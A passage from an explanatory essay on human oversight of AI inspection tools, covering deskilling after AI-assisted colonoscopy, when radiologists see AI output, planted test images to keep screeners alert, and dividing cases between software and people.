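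In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the study is not a reason to abandon AI. They suggest that doctors who get reliable prompts may practise detection less and give more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. That would be harmless as long as somebody could still detect growths when the AI failed. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling practice with the AI turned off.

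In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating. They also raise a problem with trials that seem to show a benefit. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, but many observational studies found no benefit. If doctors in the trials became worse at detecting adenomas without AI, the trials would overstate AI's benefit. If their detection rate without AI fell as much as it did in Poland, that fall would account for about three-quarters of the 8.1-point gain. No one has shown that this happened, but researchers could check by recording how well the doctors in a trial performed before they first used the AI.

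People often suggest rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work to preserve their skills. The Polish centres already did something similar, because the same doctors worked some days with AI and some without. If the fall was real, this rotation did not prevent it. Deliberate practice with feedback might work better than ordinary shifts with the software off. Railways also have reason to keep inspectors in practice, because they will need people who can still inspect track well by eye if the waiver's automatic return to twice-weekly visual inspection takes effect.

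### Changing when and how people see the machine's output

If people see the software's result only after recording their own, it cannot influence their first search. In PRAIM, a German study of routine breast screening, alerts shown after the radiologist's assessment led to 204 cancer diagnoses. This is good evidence that such alerts can catch some cancers that radiologists first missed, though radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts.

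Reading an image before seeing the AI's assessment does not ensure that people combine the two opinions well. In one part of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then read them again with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order affected the quality of the diagnoses. Their model, in which radiologists underweight the AI's assessment and treat it as independent of their own, also drew on data from this group. Forming an opinion first evidently did not prevent those errors.

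In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI result. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as often that they trusted it more than their own judgment. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A second look can therefore correct an oversight, but it can also make a reader more certain without any new evidence from the image.

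Hiding the software's output from the reader altogether keeps the two readings independent. The ScreenTrustCAD breast-screening study used this design, and one radiologist plus AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists. The panel that discusses the flagged cases still has to decide which reading to accept.

Another option is to show only the predictions that help. The chest X-ray results suggest hiding uncertain predictions, because these made radiologists perform worse. The results give weaker support for showing confident predictions. When the program was confident that a condition was absent, seeing its prediction helped radiologists, but they were still less accurate than the program alone.

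Explaining the software to users in advance does not seem to be enough to make them weigh its findings correctly. Agarwal and colleagues gave the radiologists written instructions, a video, accuracy figures and 50 example cases, then made them pass a comprehension test. The instructions said the software used only the X-ray. In a survey afterwards, only 16% of the radiologists thought the software was inaccurate. They still gave it too little weight and treated its evidence as independent of their own.

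Another remedy is to explain each result. Van de Sande and colleagues propose interfaces that show how uncertain the AI is and which part of the image prompted its result, but this is an untested recommendation. The results so far suggest that a mark showing where to look may be more useful than an overall opinion. Colonoscopy software, which marks growths, and the MASAI software, which marked suspicious areas as well as giving scores, both showed a benefit in randomised trials. The chest program gave only probabilities. However, these studies differ in many other ways, and a mark in the wrong place can draw attention away from the real defect.

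### Planted test images

Airport security already uses planted targets through threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real traveller's bag. The screener learns afterwards that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted images also help people find real targets.

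In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among 12 shapes. Only 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 planted targets with feedback to 250 ordinary displays helped the students find more of the unplanted targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The results were similar whether the planted targets came throughout the session or the extra displays came in one block halfway through.

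But the benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students searched for both T and O, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the tests. Eye tracking suggested that they had become better at directing their gaze towards that letter's features, without inspecting more of the display. This seriously limits the method's use in industrial inspection, because planting signals from worn steam generator tubes might help analysts notice wear but do little to help them notice a new form of corrosion.

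The number of planted targets needed is another difficulty. In the experiment, 75 of the 300 displays (25%) contained a target, either planted or ordinary. To reach that prevalence where 1% of items are defective, a factory would have to add about 32 defective images for every 100 real ones. That would increase the reading work by almost a third and cancel much of what automation saves. Planting fewer might still help, but the experiment does not show how much.

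Other studies are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways of improving the search for rare targets, including making people work in pairs and slowing them down. Only bursts of searches with common targets and feedback helped, and those also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues list other researchers' methods that also failed, such as showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at.

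Planted images are more clearly useful for measuring how often reviewers miss things. Evans and colleagues used only 100 over nine months, too few to make cancer seem common but enough to show that the practice missed 30% of the planted cancers. None of the radiologists reported noticing that the cases were not part of their ordinary work. The "Judas" tubes described in the Braidwood notice use the same principle. Planted cases that the software gets wrong also directly measure whether reviewers catch its errors, which ordinary agreement rates cannot do.

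### Giving each case to a person or to the machine

It may be better not to ask people to combine their own judgment with the software's if they do it badly. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign chest X-rays to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. In their main calculation, which covers airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), they assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and that a false positive is half as bad as a missed finding.

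If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's time costs more than the errors it would prevent. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every case alone, the division of cases that produces the fewest costly errors also saves an average of $4.90 of the $10 that a radiologist's time costs per case.

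Joint reading does poorly in this calculation because it is second best in almost all cases. The AI alone does better than a radiologist who can overrule it when it is confident that a condition is absent, and a radiologist does better without the distraction of the AI when it is uncertain. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, joint reading would become the best choice for many more cases once a miss cost more than $100. The case for separating people from software therefore depends on how people currently use the software, and better training or displays could weaken that case.

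Agarwal and colleagues calculated these savings from experimental data and did not try the assignment in a hospital. They also considered one condition at a time, while a radiologist looks for many at once. If the AI rules out airspace opacity, someone may still have to check the X-ray for a broken rib, and much of the time saving would disappear.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) went further and tested a similar policy, though on fact-checking instead of images. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave the rest to people, who could see its prediction. Showing people the prediction brought almost no benefit over letting them decide without it, but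 in this task there was no reason to hide it.

These results may not apply to every kind of inspection. In MASAI, radiologists who could see the AI's output found more cancers than radiologists working without it. Because MASAI was a randomised trial in working practice, it is stronger evidence about breast screening than the chest X-ray calculation. It did not test letting the software decide high-confidence cases alone, so that policy might do better or worse than joint reading.

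Any rule that sends only uncertain cases to people also needs software that is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. This can stop being true when the equipment changes or a defect is unfamiliar. For example, a rule based on the verdicts of the ultrasonic network trained on saw cuts would have sent inspectors none of the 128 images of fatigue cracks.
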